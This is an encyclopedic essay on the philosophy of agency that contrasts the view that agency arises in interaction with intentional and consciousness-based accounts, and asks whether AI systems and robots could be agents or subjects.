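# Interactive subjectivity: agency as a product of interaction between an entity and its environment

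## What it means to locate agency in interaction

Interactive subjectivity is the view that being a subject and being able to act arise in an entity's interactions with its surroundings and with other entities. If the view is right, nobody could tell whether an entity is an agent by examining it alone. Two better-known accounts place the deciding fact inside the entity. In the first, an agent is anything that acts on beliefs and intentions, and in the second, a subject is anything that has conscious experience.

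Two systems are usually called coupled when each continuously changes the other's behaviour. Two people carrying a table through a narrow doorway are an example. The one in front walks backwards and cannot see the frame, while the one behind sees the frame but not the step. When one end dips, the carrier at the other end feels the change through the wood and lifts, which makes her partner turn a little sooner than he meant to. The table goes through on its side, at an angle neither of them chose. An observer could attribute every push to one person or the other, but each push was a response to a push from the far end, so the tilting as a whole is hard to assign to either person.

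The example proves little by itself, because both carriers were agents before they picked up the table. It may involve nothing more than two agents with a shared plan. The interactive view goes further by extending what seems true of the tilting to agency in general, including the carriers' own.

An agent, in the broadest sense, is an entity that acts, rather than one to which things merely happen. Chai and Railton (2026) describe agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon, or with, other agents. This definition includes joint action but leaves open what acting requires, and accounts of agency disagree on that. In ethics, a moral agent can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible by others. A moral patient is an entity whose treatment matters for its own sake. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship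 between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also distinguish moral agency from basic and autonomous agency, so a system could in principle act without being morally responsible for anything. They think current AI systems lack genuine agency, even of the basic kind, because these systems work within objectives that someone else has fixed.

### Two senses of "subject"

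The word "subject" is harder, because philosophers use it in two senses, often without distinguishing them. A subject can be a being with a point of view, to which the world appears in some way, or a source of action that is responsible for what it does. It seems possible to be a subject in one sense but not the other. A company signs contracts, but few people think it has a point of view. A patient who is awake but paralysed by a drug has a point of view but can do almost nothing. Not everyone accepts this separation. Brizio and Tirassa (2016), in *Biological Agency*, hold that agency makes sense only in the first person.

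Having a point of view is close to phenomenal consciousness, experience that feels like something to the one who has it, such as an ache or the taste of coffee. *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (2026) distinguishes this felt character from wakefulness and from the ability to report one's states. It defines subjectivity more narrowly, as the structured way in which a world is given to a subject. For example, things may appear to the subject as inviting or threatening. Experience may also occur without a point of view. Losoncz (2025), in *Who Is the Subject?*, discusses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's claim that people can enter states of pure consciousness that contain no first-person perspective. Metzinger therefore declines to call these states subjective.

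Both senses developed late. According to Losoncz, the Latin *subjectum* translated Aristotle's *hypokeimenon*, "that which lies beneath", and referred to something passive. A metaphysics handbook of 1680 still defines a subject as what receives something. Medieval followers of Averroes could even deny that a human being is the subject of his own thinking, since in their theory he only supplies the images that a separate, universal intellect works on. The idea of an active subject emerged later from combining Aristotle's vocabulary with Augustine's idea that the mind knows itself directly. By the nineteenth century, Victor Cousin was equating the subject with the self, freedom and the will. The experiential sense became central to English-language philosophy only in the late twentieth century, with texts such as Thomas Nagel's essay on what it is like to be a bat.

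Some thinkers have disputed the idea of an active subject for most of its history. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg proposed saying "it thinks" instead of "I think", just as one says "it lightens" when lightning flashes. Michel Foucault denied that there is a founding subject and held that practices of subjection or liberation constitute the subject. The interactive view has precursors in this tradition, but Foucault and his contemporaries were writing about people under the influence of language and power. They did not offer a general theory of what an agent is.

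Russian authors who write about AI tend to use one word, *субъектность* (literally "subjectness"), for both subjectivity and agency, and their debate shows how this can blur the two. Leshkevich (2024), in *The problem of subjectivity of neural networks*, lists consciousness, emotion, reflection, will and goal-directed action among the traditional marks of subjectness. She also counts autonomy, choice between alternatives and operation without a direct command as signs of it in neural networks. She sees a "glimmer" of subjectness in what she calls interactive AI, meaning systems that break a high-level goal into steps and direct other programs to carry them out. The word "interactive", she notes, implies an ability to act and to take part in action. Her evidence for the glimmer is thin, since her description of these systems draws on a news-site article from January 2024 about where the technology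 was heading. Yet she doubts that conscious networks could arise, because she holds that thought does not reduce to computation.

The two verdicts are compatible because she grants the systems a trace of agency but not a mind. They look contradictory when the same word is used for both senses.

Other contributors use one sense without distinguishing it from the other. Budanov (2024), in *The Technosubject and Anthroposocial Problems of Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI by what it does, as increasingly a subject of communication and decision-making. Nedyak (2025), in *Is Dialogue with a Technosubject Possible?*, published in the same journal, approaches the "technosubject" through functional signs of consciousness, including a global workspace (a mechanism that makes information available throughout a system) and reflection on one's own processing. Because these criteria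 differ, readers of the two papers could agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is a subject.

Translation adds to the confusion, because the same Russian term is put into English in different ways. The English abstract of Leshkevich's paper has "subjectivity", Gribkov (2024), in *Non-subjective artificial intelligence in the system of subject-object relations*, has "subjectiveness", and Nikolaeva, Kamaleeva and Nikolaev (2023), in *New Subjectness in the Conditions of Sociotechnical Space*, use both "subjectness" and "subjectivity" in one abstract. Russian has a separate word for agency, *агентность*, but according to Zaikova, in *Agency of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, its emphasis has moved from autonomous intention towards technical autonomy and the social effects of human-machine interaction. Chinese presents a similar difficulty, as *Can an AI Agent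 be a Moral Subject* (2026) uses "moral subject" where an English-speaking philosopher would write "moral agent". The safest practice is to say "agency" for being a source of action and "point of view" for the other sense, whatever word an author uses.

### Cause, constitution and status

"Agency arises in interaction" can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The weakest claim is that interaction causes agents to come into being. El Maouch and Jin draw on cultural-historical activity theory, a school of psychology that goes back to Lev Vygotsky, to make a claim of this type about the "causal emergence" of agency and of the sense of ownership. The causal claim is compatible with every account of agency. Someone who thinks that agents are systems with intentions can agree that children acquire most of their intentions by living among other people, and someone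 who ties subjecthood to experience can agree that a brain needs stimulation in order to develop. On either account, an agent that interaction has produced could still be an agent when alone on a raft. The dispute is therefore over the two stronger claims.

The constitutive claim is that interaction is part of agency, as flour is part of a loaf, and not only a cause of it, as an oven is. One rough test is to imagine that the interaction stops now but the entity's past stays the same. If agency would stop too, interaction was doing more than producing it. *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (2014), a work on the enactive approach, contains a strong version of the claim. It holds that interactions constitute the distinction between agent and environment, and that an individual's relationships belong to its cognitive system as much as its internal structures do.

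Authors who make this claim often shift to the causal one. *Synthetic Cognitive Development* also states that a cognitive system cannot *form* itself apart from others, which is a claim about origins that a defender of inner intentions could accept. It then cites the "Interactive Brain Hypothesis" of Ezequiel Di Paolo and Hanne De Jaegher, the extreme possibility that all social brain mechanisms depend on interactive elements "either developmentally or in the present". Dependence during development is causal, and only dependence in the present could be constitutive. Because the hypothesis allows either, evidence for it might support only the causal claim.

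A Japanese simulation study makes the constitutive claim more concrete. According to its summary in KAKEN, a database of publicly funded research, *主体性*, another single word for agency and subjectivity, lies in the interaction itself and does not derive from one person's movement. The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to produce simulated agents that could distinguish a live partner, which used a neural network to respond in real time, from a replay of movements recorded in an earlier interaction. Making this distinction counted as detecting the partner's agency. Because a recording can reproduce a live partner's movements exactly, an agent could identify it only by its failure to respond. The successful agents combined overall robustness to noise with sensitivity to the timing of contact.

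The simulation's support for the constitutive claim is less clear. Unlike a recording, a live partner has the capacity to respond even when it is not interacting, and the interaction may only reveal that capacity to others. Similarly, striking a match reveals that it is flammable, but the striking is not part of its flammability. A defender of the claim would reply that responding, unlike burning, requires two parties throughout, and the simulation's result is consistent with either view.

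The constitutive claim often comes with a more modest one, that any definition of agency has to refer to an environment. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser made this point in 1997, and *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) repeats it. It is hard to deny, since a robot built for warehouses does nothing useful on the sea floor. But it does not show that interaction constitutes agency. A substance is poisonous only relative to some organism, yet the chemistry that makes it poisonous is all in the substance.

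The last and most radical of the three is the status claim, that being an agent means having a standing that others give in interaction, roughly as a player is goalkeeper because she counts as one in the game. If the table scratches the door frame, one carrier may say "You pushed," and the other may apologise. On the status claim, such exchanges settle who the agent was, and there is no deeper fact for them to get right. Tulchinskii (2023), in *Subjectivity as Problem and Focal Point for Interdisciplinarity*, applies the same idea to childhood. Adults tell a small child that the cup didn't just fall, and that the child dropped it and could have not dropped it. This takes the child out of the chain of causes and makes it the cause of what happened, and by about the third year the child has begun to call itself "I". For Tulchinskii, freedom derives from the responsibility that other people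 place on us.

His story can also be read as supporting only the weaker causal claim, that blame trains a child who then really has self-control, whether or not anyone still blames the child. The status claim needs the further premise that the ascription always remains necessary, which a developmental sequence cannot show.

Nikolaeva and colleagues go further than Tulchinskii in one respect, since they don't think assigning roles requires people. Drawing on actor-network theory, which treats both humans and things as parties to action, they hold that the interaction itself determines which party is subject and which is object, and that no one can know this in advance. They add that objects exist independently of one another. These claims are consistent only if existing and being a subject are separate matters, which the status claim requires anyway. *From Interiority to Interaction*, on robots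 and chatbots in Japanese society, offers a more concrete case. These machines maintain emotional bonds, take part in rituals and assume kinship roles, and their success depends less on anything inside them than on how the interaction goes and how flexibly people accommodate them. But this observation is about roles, and a machine can fill the role of a grandchild at a family ritual without anyone present believing that it is one.

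### The name and its limits

"Interactive subjectivity" is a descriptive label for a family of views, not the name of a school. Searches in English, Russian and Chinese have turned up no founding text that uses the phrase in this sense. Leshkevich comes nearest when she writes of a glimmer of subjectness in interactive AI, but she is describing a type of product and does not argue that interaction makes a subject.

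Several related views have established names and somewhat different topics. Bickhard (2016) defends an "interactivist model", which is largely a theory of how a system can know anything about its environment. He starts from the recogniser of automata theory, a device that ends in a certain state if it has read a certain string of inputs. In his version, the environment generates the string, partly in response to the device's own outputs, so the device's final state carries information about the sort of environment it has interacted with. Dreier (2021), in *Subjectivity and?*, works in the tradition of critical psychology and grounds human subjectivity in a person's participation in the situations of everyday life. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026) treats intelligence as emerging in interaction rather than residing inside bounded systems. Extending that claim from intelligence to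 agency takes a further argument, because a system might solve problems only by interacting with others and still be a poor candidate for an agent.

The label "interactive subjectivity" is flawed because "subjectivity" suggests experience to most English readers, while the claims above are nearly all about action. Someone could accept the constitutive claim in full and have no opinion on whether a thermostat feels anything. The label also covers people who disagree about which things can be agents. Stapleton and Froese, in *The Enactive Philosophy of Embodiment*, hold that any genuine agent must have a living body, which rules out a thermostat however much it interacts with the room. Nikolaeva and colleagues treat every object as an active party with equal standing, so they would count the thermostat as an agent.

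## The intentional account: agents act on beliefs, desires and plans

On the intentional account, a thermostat is an agent only if it has beliefs and desires to act on, and most defenders of the account would say it has none. Their argument starts with people, and compares movements that look the same. For example, a man blinks because dust has blown into his eye, and his friend closes one eye just as quickly to let him know she is joking. The wink is something she did, while the blink happened to him.

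Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the general problem by asking what is left if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Descartes, Hobbes and Hume had already given a simple answer, that desires or acts of will cause actions but not other movements. If something like this is right, the difference between the wink and the blink lies in the person. Dust in the air or a joke in the conversation would be evidence about which had occurred, but would not make the movement a blink or a wink. The friend would still have winked if the man had left the room a second earlier without her noticing.

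### Reasons, causes and plans

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional if a certain question "Why?" applies to it, the one that asks for the agent's reason. In her best-known example, a man is moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he answers that he is operating a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he answers that he is pumping water. Asked why again, he answers that the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people in the house because he thinks this will bring world peace. Each answer gives a wider description of the same activity, and together they show how he thinks the means lead to the end. Suppose the pump also squeaks and wakes a child next door. If the man is asked why he is waking the child and replies that he didn't know he was, the question does not apply, and he is not waking the child intentionally.

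Anscombe concluded that people who act intentionally know without observation what they are doing. A teacher has to look at the board to know what a colleague is writing, but not to know what she is writing herself. Donald Davidson doubted that this knowledge is always present. Someone who presses hard on a stack of carbon paper may be making ten copies on purpose without knowing that the tenth is coming out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out a weakness in testing for this knowledge by asking people why they are doing something. The question reveals that they are doing it, so what they know afterwards may come from the question.

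Davidson's own theory became the standard one. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), he held that a person who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards actions of some kind, and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. He argued that the attitude and the belief together cause the action. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He would also like a cream soda, which he believes Gus sells. Either desire gives him a reason to go, but he goes for the haircut. Davidson saw no way to explain this except that the desire for a haircut caused Larry to go and the desire for soda did not. Opponents of the causal theory have since offered another explanation, based on whether Larry would still have gone if Gus had sold soda but not cut hair.

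An older objection was that intentions cannot cause actions because the two are logically connected. A driver cannot intentionally signal a turn without intending to signal, whereas causes and effects are supposed to be logically independent. Davidson replied that such connections can come from the way people describe things. For example, a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sun and the burn are separate.

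The theory also explains much about responsibility. In another of Davidson's examples, a naval officer torpedoes a ship he thinks is the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*. Sinking the *Bismarck* was his action, even though he didn't do it intentionally, because what he did was intentional under another description. If a wave had thrown him against the firing button, the ship would still have sunk, but nobody would count him as the agent. A person's actions can therefore include consequences he never considered. Whether he deserves blame for them is a separate question, and his intentions may excuse him.

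Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature", which interactive accounts directly oppose. He thought the surroundings affect which descriptions are true of a movement, but not whether it is an action. He recognised that some movements are hard to separate from the things they move. Most people, for example, cannot make the finger movements for tying shoelaces without laces. He replied that we can still describe the finger movement itself, as moving the fingers in just the way required to tie the laces. This may be enough for his purpose of treating the motion of the fingers as one event and the motion of the laces as its effect. But the fingers depend on the pull of the laces throughout, much as the table carriers' hands depend on each other.

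Davidson's examples are mostly short actions, such as flicking a switch. Michael Bratman has argued since the 1980s that beliefs and desires are not enough to explain activities that take days or years. A woman may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, and still do nothing until she intends to go. Suppose she can also take one holiday a year and finds Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally attractive. Davidson had come to identify an intention with a judgement that an action is desirable, but here no such judgement favours either place. Once she decides on Daytona Beach, her intention ends the deliberation, and her later choices, such as which hotel to book and how long to stay, have to fit it. The intention can play this role only if she does not readily reconsider it, because other people cannot make arrangements with someone who keeps changing her mind.

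Plans are probably the hardest part of the intentional account to explain as a product of interaction. A plan for a holiday in June can guide what someone does at her desk in January, when nothing around her is connected with the holiday. Some philosophers doubt that this requires a special mental state. Sergio Tenenbaum argues that the same rational requirements apply to carrying out a plan and to being in the middle of any action, which would make Bratman's future-directed intentions superfluous. Even on his view, though, she is still pursuing an end through all the steps.

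### The climber and the rope

Davidson also gave a classic example of a gap in the causal theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The belief and the desire so unnerve him that his hands loosen. They gave him a reason to loosen his hold, and they caused his hands to loosen, but he never chose to let go and the loosening was not an action.

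This is a deviant causal chain, in which the right mental states cause the right movement in the wrong way. Adding another mental state does not solve the problem. If the belief and desire first make the climber want to loosen his hold, that want may be what unnerves him. Davidson accepted that the states have to cause the movement "in the right way", but despaired of spelling out what that way is.

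In other cases, the chain goes wrong only after the person has acted. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser require that an intended result come about roughly as the agent planned, and the man did not plan to kill his enemy by causing a stampede. This requirement seems to deal with the shooting but not with the climber, who has not begun to carry out any plan.

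For the climber, Mele proposes that the intention must be the proximate cause of the action, with nothing like an attack of nerves in between. But nerve signals and muscle contractions always come between an intention and a movement of the hand, so a defender has to explain why these links are acceptable and trembling is not. Other replies appeal to sensitivity. Someone letting go on purpose would pull his fingers away harder if the rope turned out to be sticky, and would do something else if he noticed a safety latch holding the rope to his hips. The frightened climber's hands would not adjust in either way. Harry Frankfurt thought the mistake was to look only at what comes before a movement. For him, a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it is happening.

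Sensitivity and guidance are the more promising replies, since they identify control as what the climber lacked. They also bring the intentional account closer to the interactive one. To control his grip, the climber has to register what the rope is doing, so the difference between acting and slipping now depends partly on his relation to the rope. But the concession is limited, because sensitivity concerns what he would do if the rope were different, and he can have this capacity even if the rope never changes. The aim that guides his adjustments is also still his own.

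In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci proposes abandoning the attempt to rescue causal theories and basing an account of action on the intuition that control identifies agency. Such an account might count systems as agents if they control their movements but have no beliefs, although a supporter of the intentional account could reply that the relevant kind of control requires an aim that only a mind can supply.

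There is no agreed solution. *An attempt at a general solution to the problem of deviant causal chains* (2024) starts from skilful performance and extends its answer to perception and knowledge, where similar problems arise, such as a well-grounded belief that is true only by luck. *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (2025) examines devices that let a person operate a machine through brain signals, on the grounds that the line between having and lacking control can be subtle. Some philosophers have argued that non-causal theories face parallel difficulties, so the problem may not favour them over the causal theory.

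### Having beliefs and being predictable

So far the account has assumed that people have beliefs and desires. Applying it to a machine requires a way to tell whether the machine has them, and John Searle and Daniel Dennett gave opposing answers.

Searle held that minds have intrinsic intentionality. A thirsty person's thought is about water whether or not anyone interprets it, whereas the word "water" on a page is about water only because people use it that way. His 1980 Chinese room argument applies this distinction to computers. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies the characters the rules prescribe, and passes them back. His answers convince the people outside that he is fluent, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running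 a program also manipulates symbols according to their form, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

Some critics replied that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, and he would still not understand Chinese. Other critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to things. Searle thought this would only give the man more symbols, some of which came from a camera.

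Searle's second answer matters for the interactive view because it implies that no amount of interaction with the world could turn symbol manipulation into understanding. It is not clear that this answer is justified, because the critics had proposed that understanding might belong to the whole robot as it interacts with its surroundings, and Searle again looked for it in the man. Even if it is, the argument is about understanding, so it counts against a computer's agency only if acting requires beliefs with intrinsic intentionality.

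Dennett rejected the idea of intrinsic intentionality. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means working out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess program will usually do better by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by studying its code. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs in the full sense, since there is nothing more to having them. A lectern does not meet this standard, because describing it as wanting to stay where it is predicts nothing that we couldn't predict from its weight.

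Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, uses the intentional stance to define agency for AI systems. A system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. Ward treats this as essentially equivalent to the system adapting robustly across a range of environments to achieve coherent goals. A program trained to play Go may adapt well only within the game. Language models are more general, but Ward notes that irrelevant features of a prompt may change their behaviour.

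One condition can hold without the other, because usefulness depends partly on who is describing the system. An engineer with unlimited time and a complete account of a system's circuits might not need to attribute beliefs to it, but the system would still adapt in the same way. Dennett's answer was that such an engineer would miss a real pattern in the behaviour.

Dennett therefore stands between the internal and the interactive views. Like the interactive view, his position implies that nobody could settle whether something is an agent by examining its internal mechanism, because very different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of behaviour in an environment. But he still ascribes beliefs to an individual system, and someone could predict its behaviour without ever interacting with it. Treating a lectern as an agent also doesn't make it one, however many people do so. According to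 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, most supporters of the standard theory assume, unlike Dennett, that a system has mental states only if it has the right internal states with the right representational contents.

### Cats, drivers and robots

Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, complains that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to give positive accounts of more elementary forms of agency. A cat stalking a bird seems to act in a sense in which a fire burning a log does not. Davidson thought that having beliefs requires language, so on his view the cat has no beliefs. This distinguishes the cat from a person but doesn't explain what the cat has that the fire lacks.

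One response is to grant beliefs and desires to animals whenever this best explains what they do, but it is often difficult to tell when it does. Kim Sterelny has argued that where a desire plausibly explains an animal's behavior, a drive, which need not represent anything, can sometimes explain it equally well. Intuitions are not much help, because people readily see beliefs and intentions even in the movements of animated objects.

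Similar doubts arise about much of what people do. A driver changes gear without thinking about it, and a jazz musician answers a phrase as soon as she hears it. Critics of the standard theory argue that explaining every adjustment by a separate mental representation would be clumsy and needlessly complicated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, defenders of the theory reply that the relevant mental states need not be conscious and that a general intention can activate automatic routines. The driver intends to get somewhere, for example, and the musician intends to play. This seems a good reply for people, who usually have such intentions in the background, but it is less helpful for the cat.

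A more modest defence is that the intentional account describes one important kind of agency, alongside simpler kinds, perhaps including that of bacteria, which regulate their exchanges with their surroundings. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) likewise do not require an AI agent to have mental states analogous to ours. Their example is a robot that crosses a room and carries out complex tasks there without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. But if some agents have no beliefs or desires, then acting on beliefs and desires is not what makes something an agent, and a defender needs some other account of what all agents have in common.

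### Giving reasons to someone

Anscombe's test has also inspired an argument that intentional agency is relational. Zhang and Varshney point out in *Conceptualizing Agency* that the question "Why?" implies another person who can interpret and challenge the answer. An artist sketching a robot can explain his shading because he learned among other artists what shading does. The argument fits Anscombe's view better than Davidson's, because she does not treat an agent's knowledge of what he is doing as a separate event that precedes and causes the action. This gives her less reason to locate that knowledge inside his head.

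Joint action offers some support for the interactive view. A sailor hauling on a rope may not know why it needs hauling, although the captain does. If asked for a reason, the sailor can refer the question to the captain and still count as acting intentionally. Yet a defender of the intentional account can say that the sailor has a reason of his own, since he wants to do his part and believes that he does it by following the captain's order.

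The general argument has a similar limit. The fact that the artist learned from other people how to give reasons supports only the causal claim. If the argument requires only that someone *could* ask for a person's reasons, then even a castaway alone on a raft meets that requirement. What counts as a good answer may still depend on shared standards. But to show that intentional agency depends on relationships at the time of acting, Zhang and Varshney would have to show that a person loses her reasons when she loses her community.

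They also deny that an AI tool could be the other participant in such an exchange, because it lacks the consciousness that mutual reason-giving requires. In their view, the artist would still be working alone even if a program asked about his shading, objected to his answer and suggested a better one.

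## The consciousness-based account: a subject is whoever has experience

According to Zhang and Varshney, entities must be conscious to give each other reasons. On the consciousness-based account, an entity must be conscious to be a subject at all, and a system that feels nothing can only appear to act.

Thomas Nagel gave the best-known description of experience in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). He wrote that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. Bats find their way by echolocation, a sense that people lack. Someone who studied a bat's ears and brain, or imagined spending the day upside down in an attic, would at best learn what it would be like for a person to live as a bat does. Nagel concluded that facts about experience are tied to a particular point of view, whereas physical descriptions are meant to be independent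 of any point of view.

Nagel also thought that beliefs and desires, as the intentional account uses them, could not explain experience, because an observer could ascribe them to a robot that behaved like a person but experienced nothing. He added in a footnote that such a robot might be impossible, because anything complex enough to behave like a person might have experiences. But if so, he thought, nobody could discover it merely by analysing the concept of experience.

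Phenomenologists, who study how things appear in experience, add that a subject is aware of its experience as its own. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a man counting cigarettes is attending to the cigarettes and not to himself. If a friend asks what he is doing, he answers at once that he is counting. Sartre took this to show that the man was already aware of the counting as his own. Dan Zahavi and others call this awareness the minimal self. It requires no memories or life story and comes before any reflection.

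The usual argument for the minimal self is that reflection could not produce it. Fuchs (2022), in *Understanding Sophia*, applies this argument to a four-legged robot that lost a leg and learned to walk on the other three by revising a model of its own body. The model could give the robot self-awareness only if the robot recognised it as a model of itself, as a person recognises herself in a mirror. That would require some prior self-awareness, and adding another model would raise the same problem. Defenders of higher-order theories of consciousness disagree because they hold that one state can make another conscious without being conscious itself, which would avoid the regress.

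### From experience to agency

The minimal self gives someone a point of view but doesn't make her an agent, since a patient paralysed by a drug also has a point of view. Brizio and Tirassa try to explain how having a point of view is connected to being an agent. Most events around an animal make no difference to it, and which ones matter depends on the animal. A cat threatens a mouse but not an elephant. Each animal therefore lives in a situation that is partly its own creation, and to act is to change how that situation develops so that it becomes more pleasant. When a gazelle runs from a lion towards a river, the running is an escape because the gazelle now sees the river as something the lion might not cross, rather than as the place to drink it was an hour earlier.

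They also argue that an animal's movements do not determine how many actions it has performed. Grazing while glancing over an empty plain can be a single action, and so can staring in alarm at a dot that might be a lion. Looking for the smallest possible movement would not help, because nobody could say whether the firing of one motor neuron should count, or over what stretch of time. Brizio and Tirassa conclude that the agent sets where an action begins and ends.

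This is a good argument that actions depend on the agent's own aims. It doesn't show that the agent has to feel anything, because unfelt intentions could divide up the movements just as well. Brizio and Tirassa get from aims to experience by treating experience and "Intentionality", the capacity for meaningful relations with the world, as the same thing.

They then distinguish three grades of control system in animals. Insects are probably non-Intentional. A flying insect prepares to land when the visual texture below it expands, and prepares to take off when the texture above it expands, but it cannot tell a falling rose petal from a descending newspaper. Vertebrates are Intentional, because they experience a world of predators, food and mates. Humans are also meta-Intentional, meaning they experience themselves as part of that world. They can feel ashamed of how they look to others, and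 they can plan next year's holiday by imagining a situation different from the present one. Some other primates and cetaceans may belong in this grade, but Brizio and Tirassa think the evidence is too poor to tell.

Only the two higher grades contain agents. Brizio and Tirassa define an agent as a conscious organism that keeps trying to make its situation more to its liking, which excludes thermostats, computers and mosquitoes. They still describe every organism, including the mosquito, as coupled to its environment, so they accept much of what an interactive theorist would say about how animals work. But they count this coupling as agency only if the organism is someone to whom the outcome matters.

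The step from biology to experience is open to doubt at both ends of their scale. They argue that a gazelle must represent its situation because it could not carry a fixed list of responses to every arrangement of lion, river, herd and young. But a flexible representation might be unconscious. They infer that insects probably have nothing to be conscious of, because simple links between sensation and movement explain their behaviour. This inference relies on outside observation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that agency makes sense only from the first person. Insect behaviour may also be less simple than they suppose. Melissa Bateson and colleagues, whose work they cite, found in 2011 that honeybees responded more pessimistically to ambiguous smells after being shaken vigorously.

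Brizio and Tirassa openly assume that subjectivity is important. They do not expect any argument to persuade people who think otherwise, so they set out what follows from the assumption. Readers who reject it will find little in the paper to change their minds.

### Understanding someone

Fuchs asks whether a person can understand a robot such as Sophia, a humanoid that makes eye contact and jokes about the English weather. He means understanding *someone*, as opposed to knowing how a device works. When a friend asks for the hammer, a listener who understands her knows what a hammer is and how to hand it over. He also realises that she is addressing him and wants him to realise it. Each of them is a "you" to the other. If nobody is addressing him, he can still use the words as information, as he would an instruction manual, but he is wrong to think he has understood a speaker.

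This seems right about understanding, but it leaves open whether Sophia is a subject. In 1950, Alan Turing considered the objection that a machine might give all the right answers without being conscious. He replied that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, then the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man, which is solipsism.

Fuchs answers that people see others from the outset as fellow living beings, who were born and will die, and who need food, air and sleep. They do not infer that others have minds. He calls the form of life that people share "conviviality", and even a machine that passed Turing's test would not belong to it.

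This reply to Turing is incomplete because it describes how people come to treat one another as subjects but does not show that they are right to. Fuchs himself notes that people readily sympathise with a robotic lawnmower searching in vain for its charging station. He also cites a study of 36,070 users of Woebot, a chatbot that offers psychological support. They reported bonds with it similar to those patients form with human therapists, although they knew it was not a person. If being a subject were a status that others give through interaction, these users might have gone some way towards making Woebot a subject. Fuchs holds that no one is there to understand them, even if they feel understood.

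To show that the users are mistaken, Fuchs needs the further premise that only living things have experience. A living body has to exchange matter with its surroundings to keep its internal state within narrow limits, or it will die. In higher animals, feelings such as hunger and thirst reflect how well the body is doing. A robot has no metabolism and can break but not die, so he thinks nothing matters to it and it has nothing to feel. In his view, adding sensors and limbs would not change this, because experience requires a body that keeps itself alive.

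One could accept all of this about animals and still deny the conclusion about machines. Even if feelings serve to regulate a body, it doesn't follow that only such a body can have them. Bodily processes might matter to experience only because the brain represents them, and a machine might contain equivalent representations. Fuchs replies that brain and body affect each other in a continuous loop, so no representation can be separated from what it represents. But a critic can ask whether the loop is part of the experience or only sustains it.

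Another response is to build machines that do have something to lose. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio have proposed soft robots that would have to regulate their own condition, somewhat as animals do. Fuchs points out that these are only projects, and that Man and Damasio themselves wonder whether genuine feeling requires the chemistry of living cells.

### Timescales

Proponents of a different argument, from neurophilosophy, try to explain what a point of view is. They hold that human experience has a basic subjectivity, consisting of a perspective and a sense that the experience is one's own, and that both depend on having a point of view within the world. In their account, the brain provides this point of view by linking its own fast and slow rhythms to those of its surroundings. Bats, for example, can register ultrasonic changes that people cannot, which gives them access to a different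 part of the world. The proponents conclude that current AI systems have no point of view, and therefore no basic subjectivity, because they lack this range of linked timescales. They leave open whether future systems could have a point of view.

The evidence for the third premise comes mainly from recordings of people at rest. People whose slow brain rhythms are strong relative to their fast ones tend to score higher on a questionnaire about private self-consciousness. The brain's timescales also change when people lose consciousness. These findings suggest that timing matters to human experience, but a correlation among people cannot show that every possible subject needs the same rhythms.

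The premise about AI has weaker support. It relies partly on AlphaGo, a program that could play Go but not chess, to illustrate how inflexible such systems are. Language models now handle many kinds of task without separate training for each, so narrowness is no longer a good reason to deny them a point of view. A better reason is that their connections usually stay fixed after training, whereas a brain keeps changing as it deals with the world.

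Giving a machine more than one timescale is also fairly easy. *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* describes a simulated agent, designed by Hongju Pae, that moves around a grid with three zones, which differ only in how noisy the agent's observations are. One part of the agent chooses each move, and a slowly changing internal state, meant to work like a perspective, influences those choices. After training, the agent spent most of its time in the quietest zone. Pae then repeatedly swapped the noise levels of the quietest and noisiest zones, every forty steps in the main test. The slow state followed one path when the levels changed and a different one when they changed back, while the choice of moves mostly reacted to current conditions.

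Pae proposes this dependence on history, called hysteresis, as a measurable sign of a perspective. But the training penalised rapid change in the slow state, so some lag was to be expected. Many household thermostats also show hysteresis, because they switch the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one. A supporter of the argument from timescales could reply that a brain links a far wider range of rhythms to a far richer world, but would then have to explain how wide the range must be and why a wide range should bring experience with it.

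### Subjects with interests

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell and the philosopher Carolyn Dicey Jennings also begin with living things but reach a more permissive conclusion. In *Consciousness needs a subject* (2025), they reply to Anil Seth, who suggests in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

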